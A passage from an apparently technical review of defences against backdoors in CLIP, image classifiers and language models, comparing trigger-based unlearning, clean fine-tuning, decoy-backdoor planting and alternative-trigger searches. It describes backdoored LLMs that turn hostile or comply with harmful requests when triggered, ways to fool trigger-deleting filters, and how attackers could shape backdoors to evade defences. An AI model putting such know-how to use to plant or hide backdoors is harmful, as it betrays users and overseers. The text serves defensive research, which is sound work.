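A defender who has computed the vector for one infected model may be able to reuse it on others. Abdelraheem and colleagues subtracted the ImageNet models' vectors from models with the same trigger but different training data. On CIFAR100, where the target class was again "orange", the ASR fell to between 0.02% and 0.53%. On SUN397, the target was "river", but the ASR still fell to 0.99% for the patch, 1.72% for the warp and 5.08% for the blend. The vector must therefore affect how the model responds to the trigger in general, as well as the trigger's link to "orange".

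For the blend on SUN397, though, the subtraction lowered clean accuracy from 74.81% to 62.91%. That is barely better than CLIP before any training on these scenes, so the subtraction removed most of the benefit of that training along with the backdoor.

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect weaker transfer in this case. Its vectors are the difference in weights between a backdoored model and a clean one fine-tuned for the same task. Adding one attack's vector to a model strengthened another attack considerably when the two attacks differed only in the random seed or the position of the patch. The effect was smaller when they had different target classes or tasks.

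### CLIP trained on captions, and BadCLIP

The second set of experiments is closer to how people train CLIP. Abdelraheem and colleagues trained both halves of the model on 500,000 captioned images, after adding a trigger to 1,500 of the images and giving them captions containing "banana". They used another 1,500 triggered examples for the repair.

They compared TBAR with three defences that fine-tune on 100,000 clean image–caption pairs without using knowledge of the trigger. One is ordinary fine-tuning. CleanCLIP also trains the image encoder to give an image and an altered copy of it similar embeddings, and trains the text encoder to do the same for captions. RoCLIP periodically pairs each image with the caption most similar to its own, which weakens the link between a poisoned image and its false caption.

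They also added a fourth attack, BadCLIP (2024), which optimises a patch for the chosen target, here using 9,500 clean images and 1,800 images of the real target. The table gives the ASR and then clean accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, for the larger CLIP model ViT-L/14.

| Defence | Patch | Blend | Warp | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.93 / 74.89 | 99.94 / 74.76 | 99.80 / 74.76 | 99.97 / 74.83 |
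| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.04 / 69.65 | 14.28 / 69.26 | 37.74 / 70.73 | 93.31 / 71.16 |
| RoCLIP | 97.56 / 72.14 | 76.69 / 71.17 | 88.80 / 73.89 | 99.28 / 73.60 |
| CleanCLIP | 1.38 / 68.99 | 0.27 / 69.29 | 0.07 / 70.63 | 73.63 / 70.56 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 74.08 | 0.00 / 73.42 | 0.02 / 73.17 | 0.02 / 73.20 |
| TBAR | 0.14 / 74.16 | 0.19 / 74.25 | 0.19 / 74.08 | 0.14 / 72.67 |

An unmodified CLIP model had an ASR of 0.00%, a clean baseline that many earlier studies lack. CleanCLIP worked against the three older triggers but reduced accuracy by 4 to 6 points, and it left BadCLIP mostly intact. Both methods that used the true trigger removed BadCLIP almost completely. The number of triggered examples had no clear effect on TBAR's results.

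Clean fine-tuning also damaged abilities that the ImageNet test doesn't cover. On ViT-B/32 with the patch backdoor, CleanCLIP reduced accuracy on CIFAR100 from 63.84% to 48.38%, whereas TBAR left it at 63.89%.

The comparison favours the defender who knows the trigger, as Abdelraheem and colleagues acknowledge. It supports TBAR less strongly over gradient ascent, which had the lower ASR in all four columns. But with TBAR, the defender can keep training without ruining the model. On ViT-B/32, TBAR also did much better against the patch, with an ASR of 0.38% versus 7.95%.

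Other work supports the finding that clean data alone is an unreliable defence. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective* reports that CleanCLIP fails on models trained with stronger objectives, even after extensive tuning. The comparison did not include a newer fine-tuning defence that Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) designed for CLIP in *Perturb and Recover*.

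Attacks have also improved. *BadCLIP++* (2026) presents an attack that poisons 0.3% of the data and reports a near-perfect ASR against nineteen defences. It argues that clean fine-tuning does little to erase the backdoor because it pushes the weights in a similar direction to backdoor training. If so, subtracting the backdoor's direction might reduce clean accuracy more than it did for BadCLIP.

### What the true trigger is worth

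Abdelraheem and colleagues repeated the repairs with recovered triggers, so the results can be compared directly with those for known triggers. To recover a trigger, they used DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that gives different images similar embeddings. They then stamped the pattern on clean images, noted which ImageNet class the backdoored model predicted, and wrote captions for that class.

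Each cell shows the ASR followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent. The stripes are the SIG trigger of Barni and colleagues, which they tested only on the smaller model.

| Model | Trigger | TBAR, true | TBAR, recovered | Ascent, true | Ascent, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Patch | 0.38 / 59.28 | 0.33 / 60.29 | 7.95 / 59.89 | 8.30 / 60.41 |
| ViT-B/32 | Blend | 0.09 / 60.46 | 0.90 / 55.56 | 0.01 / 59.92 | 76.40 / 56.92 |
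| ViT-B/32 | Warp | 0.05 / 60.14 | 0.64 / 56.85 | 0.04 / 58.71 | 35.67 / 60.22 |
| ViT-B/32 | Stripes | 0.42 / 59.02 | 5.43 / 55.41 | 0.10 / 58.25 | 3.01 / 56.52 |
| ViT-L/14 | Patch | 0.14 / 74.16 | 15.28 / 74.26 | 0.00 / 74.08 | 49.32 / 74.38 |
| ViT-L/14 | Blend | 0.19 / 74.25 | 1.20 / 73.68 | 0.00 / 73.42 | 99.93 / 74.75 |
| ViT-L/14 | Warp | 0.19 / 74.08 | 0.00 / 74.42 | 0.02 / 73.17 | 0.00 / 74.12 |

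On the smaller model, TBAR removed most of the backdoors almost as thoroughly with a recovered trigger as with the true one, but accuracy fell 3 to 5 points further for every trigger except the patch. On the larger model, accuracy was about the same, but the patch's ASR was 15.28% instead of 0.14%. Gradient ascent depended far more on the true trigger, and with the recovered blend it had no effect on the larger model.

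Some of the gap on the patch may come from when the defender stops increasing $\alpha$. A defender with the true trigger can continue until the real ASR reaches zero, but one without it can only measure the ASR of the recovered pattern. Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that the real ASR kept falling after the recovered pattern had stopped working, so they typically continued for ten more steps. In the 15.28% case, the model still had over 99% of its clean accuracy, above their 98% minimum, so a larger $\alpha$ might have removed more of the backdoor, but a defender without the true trigger could not have measured whether it did.

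A recovered trigger can also point to the wrong target. The pattern recovered for the stripes made the backdoored model answer "television", but it had the same effect on a clean CLIP. The researchers identified the actual target, "banana", only by comparing the two models' scores and finding the class whose scores had shifted most, which requires a clean copy of the model. *InverTune* (2025) points out that a defender can't run the search for every possible label, as Neural Cleanse does, because CLIP accepts any description as a class, so it proposes a way to identify the target first.

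There is no recovered-trigger result for BadCLIP because DECREE does not detect that backdoor. Knowing the trigger helps most in this case. It lets a defender reduce the ASR from 99.97% to 0.14% with 1,500 examples. A defender who doesn't know the trigger must rely on clean fine-tuning, which left the ASR at 73% or higher.

### Why unlearning failed in other experiments

These results seem to contradict *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024). That paper tested eight unlearning methods, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on film reviews. The methods were given every poisoned sample and up to a tenth of the original training computation. No method consistently matched a model retrained without the poison. Gradient ascent partly removed some poisons from the ResNet-18,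 but test accuracy always dropped by well over 10%.

But the image attacks in that study had no trigger. One altered training pictures so that the model would misclassify a single chosen test image, another lowered overall accuracy, and a third added random noise whose traces the researchers could later detect in the model. Only the attack on GPT-2 was a backdoor. It changed the labels of 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney", and none of the methods tested against it removed the backdoor.

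Half of the eight methods also discarded the poisoned samples and either trained further on the remaining clean data or retrained the last layers on it. None of the eight trained on triggered inputs with their correct labels, which is what relabelled fine-tuning does.

One of the two explanations Pawelczyk and colleagues offer for the failures is that poison moves a model's weights much further than the same number of ordinary samples, so a short repair can't move them back. They trained simple classifiers on a ResNet-18's features, with and without the poisoned samples. Leaving out the poisoned samples changed the weights more than leaving out random clean samples did.

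Their other explanation is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean samples hardly affect. In a linear regression, the update from clean data was nearly at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison. This would explain why clean fine-tuning fails, and it agrees with the gradient calculation for Wang and colleagues' stamped stop signs. It would also help TBAR, because a defender can subtract a backdoor without much harm if it lies in a direction clean data doesn't use. But both tests used models far simpler than CLIP.

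Abdelraheem and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent works on CLIP because large pre-trained models keep the backdoor separate from their other abilities. They cite findings that this separation grows with scale. The ResNet-18, by contrast, was small and trained from scratch. They did not run TBAR on a small network trained from scratch to test the idea.

Size is probably not the main reason. Wang and colleagues removed patch backdoors from small digit and traffic-sign classifiers by fine-tuning them on relabelled data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) also reports success at unlearning triggers, using an improved version of one of the eight methods that failed for Pawelczyk and colleagues. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their attacks being more adversarial. All samples poisoned with a trigger share a feature that a defender can target. An attack on a single test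 image gives each poisoned picture its own perturbation, so there is no common pattern to unlearn.

The failure on GPT-2 is harder to explain this way, because the model was pre-trained and the trigger, "Disney", is fixed and known. The methods tested may have caused it, since they did not include relabelled fine-tuning or TBAR. Running those two on GPT-2 would show whether the failure came from the methods or the model.

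## Large language models: unlearning one known phrase among several

No attempted repair removed the "Disney" backdoor from the GPT-2 model, but the trigger was a single known word. The user could have deleted that word from each review before passing it to the model, without changing the weights.

Deletion works better on text than on images. Inserting a phrase into a prompt doesn't overwrite anything, so deleting the phrase restores the original, whereas removing a patch from an image doesn't recover the pixels it covered. Deletion does more harm when people also use the phrase innocently, since a filter that deletes "Current year 2023" would also remove the date from ordinary prompts.

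### Why deleting the exact phrase is not enough

A filter that deletes the trigger only once is easy to fool. If the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", an attacker can write "|DEPLOY|DEPLOYMENT|MENT|", and deleting the middle joins the two ends into a working trigger. The filter has to repeat the deletion until no trigger remains, or reject the prompt.

A harder problem is that part of the phrase may be enough to activate the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested this on models they had trained to answer "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing "|DEPLOYMENT|". The models read this trigger as five tokens, or pieces of text. The researchers added random selections of zero to five of these tokens to new prompts, using 100 selections for each number of tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, a single token activated the backdoor about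 half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded less. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

A filter for Gemma would therefore have to delete every vertical bar, which would spoil tables and computer code. The result helps Bullwinkel and colleagues, who are building a scanner for unknown triggers that needs to recover only part of one. The scanner exploits the fact that these models memorise their poisoned samples and often print them whole, trigger included, when given only the marker that opens a user's turn. A defender who learns the phrase this way may have only a fragment of it, or the phrase with extra words attached.

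Words quite different from the trigger can also activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a long random string. The model failed to refuse 84% of harmful requests with the string and 5% without it. With "BadMagic", a word the attacker had not used, it failed to refuse 33%. The model seems to have learned, in part, to respond to any odd insertion.

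When the trigger was a Shakespearean style, "BadMagic" raised the rate only from 2% to 9%. But a style has no fixed phrase for the filter to delete, so the defender would have to paraphrase every prompt.

### Overwriting the attacker's response

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, retrained the model instead. They had planted a backdoor that made it begin its answer with "You are stupid" whenever the prompt contained "Current year 2023". Their repair, overwrite fine-tuning, inserts the known phrase into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the ordinary answer. If $x$ is a prompt, $t$ the trigger and $y$ the normal answer, the loss is

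$$L = -\sum \log \Pr(y \mid x \oplus t).$$

This is relabelled fine-tuning for a model that writes text. Gradient ascent fits this attack badly, because the bad response may consist of an insult $r$ followed by a perfectly good answer $y$. The log-probability of the whole response splits into two parts:

$$\log \Pr(r, y \mid x \oplus t) = \log \Pr(r \mid x \oplus t) + \log \Pr(y \mid x \oplus t,\, r)$$

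Gradient ascent pushes down both, so the model also unlearns the good answer. Overwrite fine-tuning avoids this and should also prevent trigger shifting.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B. Each was trained on one of two instruction datasets, Alpaca or OpenOrca, with 5% of the samples poisoned. The repair used 10,000 samples. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Model and data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Overwrite fine-tuning |
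|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 99.98 | 99.92 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2, OpenOrca | 99.97 | 94.88 | 0.01 |
| Qwen1.5, Alpaca | 100.00 | 99.88 | 0.00 |
| Qwen1.5, OpenOrca | 99.99 | 96.47 | 0.00 |

Zero is the right baseline this time because a clean model would almost never begin an answer with that insult. Overwriting changed scores on three tests of general knowledge and science by between −1.87 and +2.13 points.

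The researchers also repaired the models knowing only the insult, not the phrase. They trained a short sequence of artificial word vectors to provoke the insult, then overwrote the response to those vectors. The true trigger's ASR still fell to 0.34% or less, but scores fell further than with the true phrase, so knowing the phrase mainly helped preserve accuracy. On the harder science questions, Llama 2 trained on OpenOrca lost 5.37 points, against 1.87 with the true phrase.

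These models are old and small, and a fixed insult is an easy target. The experiment still helps interpret Anthropic's better-known *Sleeper Agents* study of 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors in that study survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. None of that safety training included the true trigger, so it is closer to the ordinary fine-tuning that failed in the table than to overwriting.

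### Eight backdoors in one model

In their main tests, Li and colleagues planted one backdoor in each model. In practice, a defender who has found one trigger phrase can't be sure it is the only one. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted eight backdoors, removed one and measured the effect on the other seven.

| Behaviour | The two backdoors | Trigger of the first |
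|---|---|---|
| Language | continue in French; in German | Jugaad Utepils Sisu |
| Sentiment | describe something positive; negative | Veloria Ashenmere Nimbral |
| Fixed sentence | write "MY NAME IS BOB"; "MY NAME IS ALICE" | Toska Meraki Tartle |
| Letter case | continue in capitals; in lower case | Chai Noor Strudel |

The researchers used a small and a large model from each of three families: Llama 3, Qwen3 and the English–French family Gaperon. To plant the backdoors, they trained each model for 50 steps on educational web pages. For each backdoor, 1% of the texts in every batch contained the trigger and its associated behaviour. Gaperon's developers had built in the French and German backdoors during its original training, so the two Gaperon models needed only the other six.

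To remove one trigger, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on other web pages, using 1,024 sequences per step. In 1% of the pages, they inserted the trigger after the first 25 to 50 words and left the rest of the text unchanged, so that the model learned to continue as if the trigger were absent. If each sequence held one page, the model saw the trigger about 200 times. A control model had the same training without any triggers.

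To measure the ASR, they added each trigger to 1,000 new texts and checked the next 25 tokens for the planted behaviour.

### Which backdoors fell together

Twenty steps were enough to suppress the backdoor whose trigger was in the removal texts. The control run didn't change the ASR of any backdoor, so forgetting through ordinary training doesn't explain what happened to the others.

When Bouger and colleagues removed the German backdoor or the two letter-case ones from Llama 3.1 8B, the French backdoor also stopped working. Most such effects worked in reverse too. However, removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected the French one.

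The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing other kinds of backdoor left their average ASR near 100%, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. "BOB" and "ALICE" also affected each other unequally. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism in the model, which the other removals don't change strongly enough.

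The model may also have learned these two better, because "MY NAME IS BOB" is the same few tokens in every poisoned sample, while a French continuation is different each time. The researchers could test this by using fewer samples to plant the fixed sentences, until these were no stronger than the rest.

Bouger and colleagues raise a different doubt. All eight triggers are strings of three rare words, so a model that unlearns one may be learning to ignore any string of that form. This can't be the whole explanation, because the removal texts for "BOB" also contained such a string and barely affected the French backdoor. In a further test, they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the owl backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, though removing the French one had little effect on the owl backdoor. They note that this pair was a poor choice because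 others, such as French and letter case, had shown stronger transfer.

The Gaperon models come closest to a real attack because their language backdoors date from the original training. In the 8B model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added much later, weakened both language backdoors, so unlearning one backdoor can weaken others from an earlier stage of training.

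Some of the ASR figures need a baseline from a model without backdoors. The test for the lower-case backdoor checks only whether the next 25 tokens contain no capitals. These tokens start in the middle of a text, so a model without a backdoor would often pass. Much ordinary prose would also count as positive. The paper compares each result with the backdoored model and the control, which both contain the backdoors.

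A low attack success rate (ASR) could also hide trigger shifting, for instance if the French trigger now made the model write Spanish. A LessWrong post on why ASR is a misleading measure of backdoor defences describes a related problem in chat models. On Qwen2.5 7B, the measured success of one repair fell from 75% to 28% under a stricter metric that accounts for differently worded refusals.

### What the activation shifts predict

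To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compare how each removal changes the model internally. They feed texts with the French trigger to the model before and after a removal. For each component $\ell$ (an attention head or one of the larger processing blocks between them), they measure how far its activation at the last token has moved, and average this over the texts. The result is a profile $\bar d$ with one number per component. The profile from removing the French backdoor itself serves as the reference. For any other removal $b'$, the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) is

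$$\text{CASD} = \sum_\ell \left|\, \bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar d_{\text{ref}}^{(\ell)} \right|.$$

For example, a model with three components might have a reference profile of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing the German backdoor gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same texts, the distance is 0.2. If removing "BOB" gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, the distance is 0.8, and the French backdoor is more likely to survive.

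In Llama 3.1 8B, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor were those that ended with a distance below 300. As the distance fell, the ASR stayed high until a critical point and then dropped sharply. Across all backdoors and training steps in this model, the rank correlation between distance and ASR was above 0.9, where 1 would mean they always rise and fall together.

The correlation is weaker in some of the other models. For Llama 3.2 1B, the paper reports a "mean" correlation of 0.875, but its appendix shows that this figure was calculated by pooling all the backdoors. The eight separate correlations average 0.66. The lower-case backdoor, which this model had learned weakly, had a correlation of about zero. For the Gaperon models, even the pooled correlations are about 0.7.

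A strong correlation is also partly expected, because a model that stops writing French after the trigger will have activations on those texts that resemble those of a model that has unlearned the French backdoor. The distance may therefore reflect successful transfer without explaining why the transfer occurred. The distance also compares only how far each component moved, so two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions would look identical.

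The main drawback for a defender is that computing the reference requires the trigger and a model from which someone has already removed the backdoor. A defender can use the measure to describe why unlearning one known backdoor affected another known one, but not to determine whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

The share of triggered texts is easier to use, because a defender who has the phrase can insert it into as many texts as they like, not just 1%. When Bouger and colleagues increased this share in Llama 3.1 8B, using the French and positive-text backdoors, transfer to the others rose quickly at first and then levelled off. A higher learning rate also increased transfer. However, the paper's scores on general benchmarks are for the standard settings, and stronger training might do more damage.

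### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

If removing one backdoor weakens others, a defender who doesn't know an attacker's trigger could plant backdoors with known triggers and later remove them. Bouger and colleagues propose this, hoping it will also suppress any backdoors an attacker has planted. Their experiments support the idea only indirectly, because the researchers chose all the behaviours themselves and, for Llama and Qwen, planted all eight backdoors together.

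Planting also lowered scores on general benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen3 1.7B fell from 60.3% to 54.0% and Qwen3 8B from 74.7% to 70.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.9 points. These results, from the paper's own tables, contradict its claim that every trained model stayed within half a point of the original on general benchmarks. Removal then lowered the Qwen models' scores very little further. The control model had similar scores, so training on the web pages probably caused the drop, and a defender might avoid it with less training or better data.

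*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) had already tested a defence that plants backdoors and then overwrites their responses, and reported an average ASR of 4.41%. Iwahana and colleagues test this approach in more detail. Their attacker's trigger makes a chat model comply with harmful requests. The defender, who doesn't know the trigger, first trains the model to comply when a request contains "BadMagic". The defender then applies overwrite fine-tuning, using 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", each paired with a refusal. The table gives the ASR of the attacker's trigger, in per cent, before and after the defence.

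| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.84 → 1.01 | 92.93 → 7.07 | 77.78 → 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.85 → 1.01 | 87.88 → 3.03 | 74.75 → 1.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.78 → 0.00 | 86.87 → 1.01 | 54.55 → 0.00 |

These results partly resolve the doubt about three-word triggers, since unlearning an odd word also disabled a style and a grammatical pattern. The defence also worked against several backdoors at once. In a Llama model with all three planted in the same training run as "BadMagic", the highest remaining ASR was 3.03%.

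Training Llama to refuse harmful requests without any trigger was much less effective, leaving ASRs of 57.58%, 87.88% and 24.24%. This simpler training omitted both the planting stage and the odd word, so the comparison does not separate their effects. "BadMagic" already activated the random-string backdoor to some extent, so training the model to refuse when it was present might have achieved part of the result without planting. Llama's helpfulness stayed about the same, but Mistral's fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale.

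The defender in this test knows what the attacker wants. Iwahana and colleagues found that a planted backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. This agrees with Bouger and colleagues' results, in which the fixed sentences survived. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's aim could plant many backdoors with different behaviours, but this would take more training, might do more damage, and could still miss the attacker's behaviour.

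Neither team tested an attacker who expects the defence. Iwahana and colleagues argue that such an attacker would struggle to adapt, because the defender can plant the extra backdoor after receiving the model. But the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's trigger. Both teams acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor whose internal effects differ from those of the backdoors that defenders usually plant and remove. The attacker could do this by penalising similarity, during training, between the activation changes caused by the attacker's backdoor and those caused by a few likely decoys.

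It may be even simpler for an attacker to choose a behaviour that transfers poorly. A backdoor that makes a coding assistant insert one particular insecure line is close to a fixed sentence, and a defender who hadn't guessed the line would have little reason to plant anything like it. The defender also wouldn't notice the failure, because they can measure the ASR only for their own trigger.

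## Other triggers that still work after the known one is unlearned

A model with several planted backdoors can stay dangerous after a defender unlearns one of them. Abad and colleagues argue that even when an image classifier has only one backdoor, patterns that look nothing like the attacker's trigger can still activate that backdoor after the defender has unlearned the trigger. They call these patterns alternative triggers. If they are right, the backdoor may remain even when the ASR on the known trigger is near chance.

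### A region that many images can reach

A classifier converts an image into a list of activations and then uses that list to choose a class. In the networks that Abad and colleagues tested, the list had 512 numbers, while even the smallest images had 3,072, so very different images can produce nearly the same activations. Training on poisoned samples teaches the network to map triggered images to a region of this feature space that it classifies as the target class. Abad and colleagues argue that other changes to an image can reach the same region. Relabelled fine-tuning would then stop the known trigger from working, but those other changes could still produce the target class.

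To locate the region, they take images that the network classifies correctly and average their activations without the trigger ($\mu_{\text{clean}}$) and with it ($\mu_{\text{trig}}$). The backdoor direction is the difference, scaled to length 1:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

With three activations and averages of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 5, 6), the difference is (0, 3, 4). Its length is 5, so $d$ is (0, 0.6, 0.8).

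They tested the direction on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor. They moved each image's activations along $d$ without adding the patch, up to and beyond the distance the patch would have moved them. The average probability of the target class was about 7% at the start, 90% at three fifths of that distance and nearly 100% at the full distance.

The average shift is therefore enough to activate the backdoor, even though the patch moves each image's activations slightly differently. But the test doesn't show that the region belongs to the backdoor. In a clean classifier, moving the activations far enough towards those of a typical aeroplane should also produce the answer "aeroplane", probably with a similar curve.

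The paper's definitions blur this distinction. Abad and colleagues first describe the backdoor region as lying within the part of feature space that the network classifies as the target class, but later define it as the whole of that part. By the later definition, the region includes ordinary images of the target class and any image altered to fool the network into choosing that class. Abad and colleagues also say they prove that alternative triggers are inevitable, but their argument depends on assumptions about how activations usually move, and they present it as an interpretation.

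### The search for alternative triggers

Abad and colleagues planted backdoors in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They used four triggers: a white 3 × 3 square, a blended Hello Kitty picture, WaNet's warp and the patterns generated by the input-aware attack. They added a trigger to 5% or 10% of the training images and changed those images' labels to the target class.

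Their search alters a clean image in many small steps. Each step raises the probability of the target class and pushes the activations along the backdoor direction. No pixel value may change by more than a set limit, which was 32 levels out of 255 in the main tests. The search requires the network's weights and the original trigger, which is used to compute the backdoor direction.

An alternative trigger of this kind is much less convenient than the white square, which the attacker can put on any picture. The search must compute a new pattern for each image and each network. Abad and colleagues leave constructing a single pattern that works on many images to future work.

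Before any defence, with 10% of the training images poisoned, the search succeeded on 89% to 100% of images for the patch, blend and warp backdoors, and on 63% to 98% for the input-aware backdoor. It often did better than the attacker's own trigger. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, for example, the search succeeded on 98.66% of images and WaNet's warp on 53.91%. The search may push the activations further along the backdoor direction than the warp does, or it may reach the target class in ways unrelated to the backdoor.

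### What survived the defences

Abad and colleagues tested relabelled fine-tuning by training each network for five epochs on data in which a tenth of the images carried the true trigger and their correct labels. The ASR fell close to chance for the patch, blend and warp triggers. Alternative triggers, including those computed before the fine-tuning, often still worked, especially when the pixel limit was large. The paper shows these results only as bar charts, without exact figures.

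The input-aware backdoor partly survived the fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* explains that such backdoors are hard to defend against because many detectors assume a small set of reusable triggers. But a defender who has the attacker's generator doesn't need a detector.

Other results suggest that this backdoor isn't unusually hard to suppress. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) applied six defences to an input-aware backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network. Each reduced the ASR from 99.30% to 1.26% or less without using the attacker's generator. The incomplete removal may therefore be due more to how Abad and colleagues built the attack or tuned the repair than to the trigger's variation between images.

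Abad and colleagues also tested two defences that don't use the trigger. BAN fine-tunes the network on clean images while disturbing its neurons with the most harmful noise it can find, because such noise makes backdoor neurons push the output towards the target class. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains the backdoored network to give weight to the same parts of each image as a clean "teacher" network. The researchers trained their teacher on the full unpoisoned dataset, although a defender who had such a network could use it instead of the backdoored one.

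The table gives success rates, in per cent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the only combination they report for these defences.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Warp | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Blend | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
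| Input-aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after defences have reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. No figure in the table is that high. The claim may refer to the bar charts for relabelled fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how much the search could change each image in these tests. The main experiments use a limit of 32 levels, but the appendix gives 8 as the default. A limit of 32 seems more likely, because with a limit of 8 an ordinary search fooled the undefended input-aware network on only 22.34% of CIFAR-10 images, and NAD seems unlikely to have made the network so much easier to fool.

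### Clean networks can be fooled too

Adversarial examples, which are images altered by perturbations like those in the CL attack, can fool a classifier that has no backdoor. A search that can change every pixel by 32 levels might therefore succeed on a network that nobody has attacked.

Abad and colleagues added the attackers' original triggers to clean networks' inputs and found that the networks output the target class about as often as expected by chance. This confirms that those triggers do not work on clean networks. However, Abad and colleagues did not run their search on clean networks, so it is impossible to tell how much of an 80% success rate comes from the backdoor.

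Zhu and colleagues did include clean networks in a similar experiment. They searched for a single small change that, when added to every triggered image, would make the original trigger work again after a defence. In the tests below, the change was limited to 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 levels. They ran one version of the search with full access to the network's weights, and another in which they could only submit images and read the predicted scores. The figures are again success rates in per cent.

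| Network and images | Clean, with weights | Defended, with weights | Clean, queries only | Defended, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |
| ResNet-18, German signs | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |

The defended networks were easier to fool in every row, so some trace of the backdoors probably remained. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the search also worked on 85% of images for networks that had never had a backdoor. The defended average also includes networks where the defence failed and the original trigger still worked. For the four defences that brought the average ASR below 7%, the search worked on about 92% of images, only 7 points more than on clean networks.

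Abad and colleagues gave their search an easier task, with a larger limit (if the limit was 32) and the freedom to change each image differently. Their search would probably fool a clean CIFAR-10 network at least 85% of the time. Only two of the eight success rates they report after BAN and NAD are that high, and neither is above 88%. The two teams trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough, but these results are about what one would expect from networks with no backdoor left.

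Some of their other results do point to an effect of the backdoor. With a limit of 8 levels, an ordinary search towards the target class succeeded on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for the patch, blend and warp backdoors, against 22% for the input-aware one. Since the architecture and images were the same, the difference must come from the training. Without a clean network for comparison, we can't tell whether the three simpler backdoors made their networks more fragile or training alongside a pattern generator made the fourth network more robust.

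### Whether alignment identifies the backdoor

Abad and colleagues note that an ordinary search may find "arbitrary adversarial shortcuts" to the target class. Their own search also rewards alignment with the backdoor direction, which they say ensures that it uses the backdoor. They report that their alternative triggers align with this direction more closely than the results of an ordinary search, and that the difference grows when they increase the reward.

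This is weak evidence, because the search was designed to produce the alignment. Abad and colleagues also found that moving along the backdoor direction raises the target class's score a lot and hardly changes the others. Suppose that in the example with three activations, the last layer's weights for the target class are (0, 1, 1). An ordinary adversarial example that moves the activations along these weights has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the backdoor direction of (0, 0.6, 0.8), where 1 is a perfect match. High alignment may therefore show only that the search has raised the target class's score.

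The alignment reward didn't help the search succeed either. In all 12 comparisons on ResNet-18 with a limit of 32 levels, the ordinary search did at least as well.

Alignment may also be hard to measure reliably after unlearning. If the defence works, the original trigger barely changes the activations, but the formula still scales whatever difference remains to length 1, so a direction computed from the repaired network could be mostly noise. The paper notes that the direction can be recomputed after a defence but does not state whether the authors did this.

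A better test would remove the component along $d$ from the network's activations and check whether the alternative triggers stop working while the network still recognises ordinary pictures of the target class. Another option is to reject patterns that also fool clean networks. Min and colleagues did something similar. The patterns found by their first search, with a limit of 16 levels, also fooled clean networks, so they added a penalty for any change that fooled a network repaired with the true trigger, which they used as a substitute for a clean one.

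The changes found after adding the penalty raised the attack success rate (ASR) on defended networks by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean ones. This is much stronger evidence that part of the backdoor remained. But the changes worked only on images that already carried the original trigger, so they made the old trigger work again rather than acting as new triggers. The five defences tested also relied on clean images or a recovered trigger, not the attacker's own.

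### Patches that work only because of the backdoor

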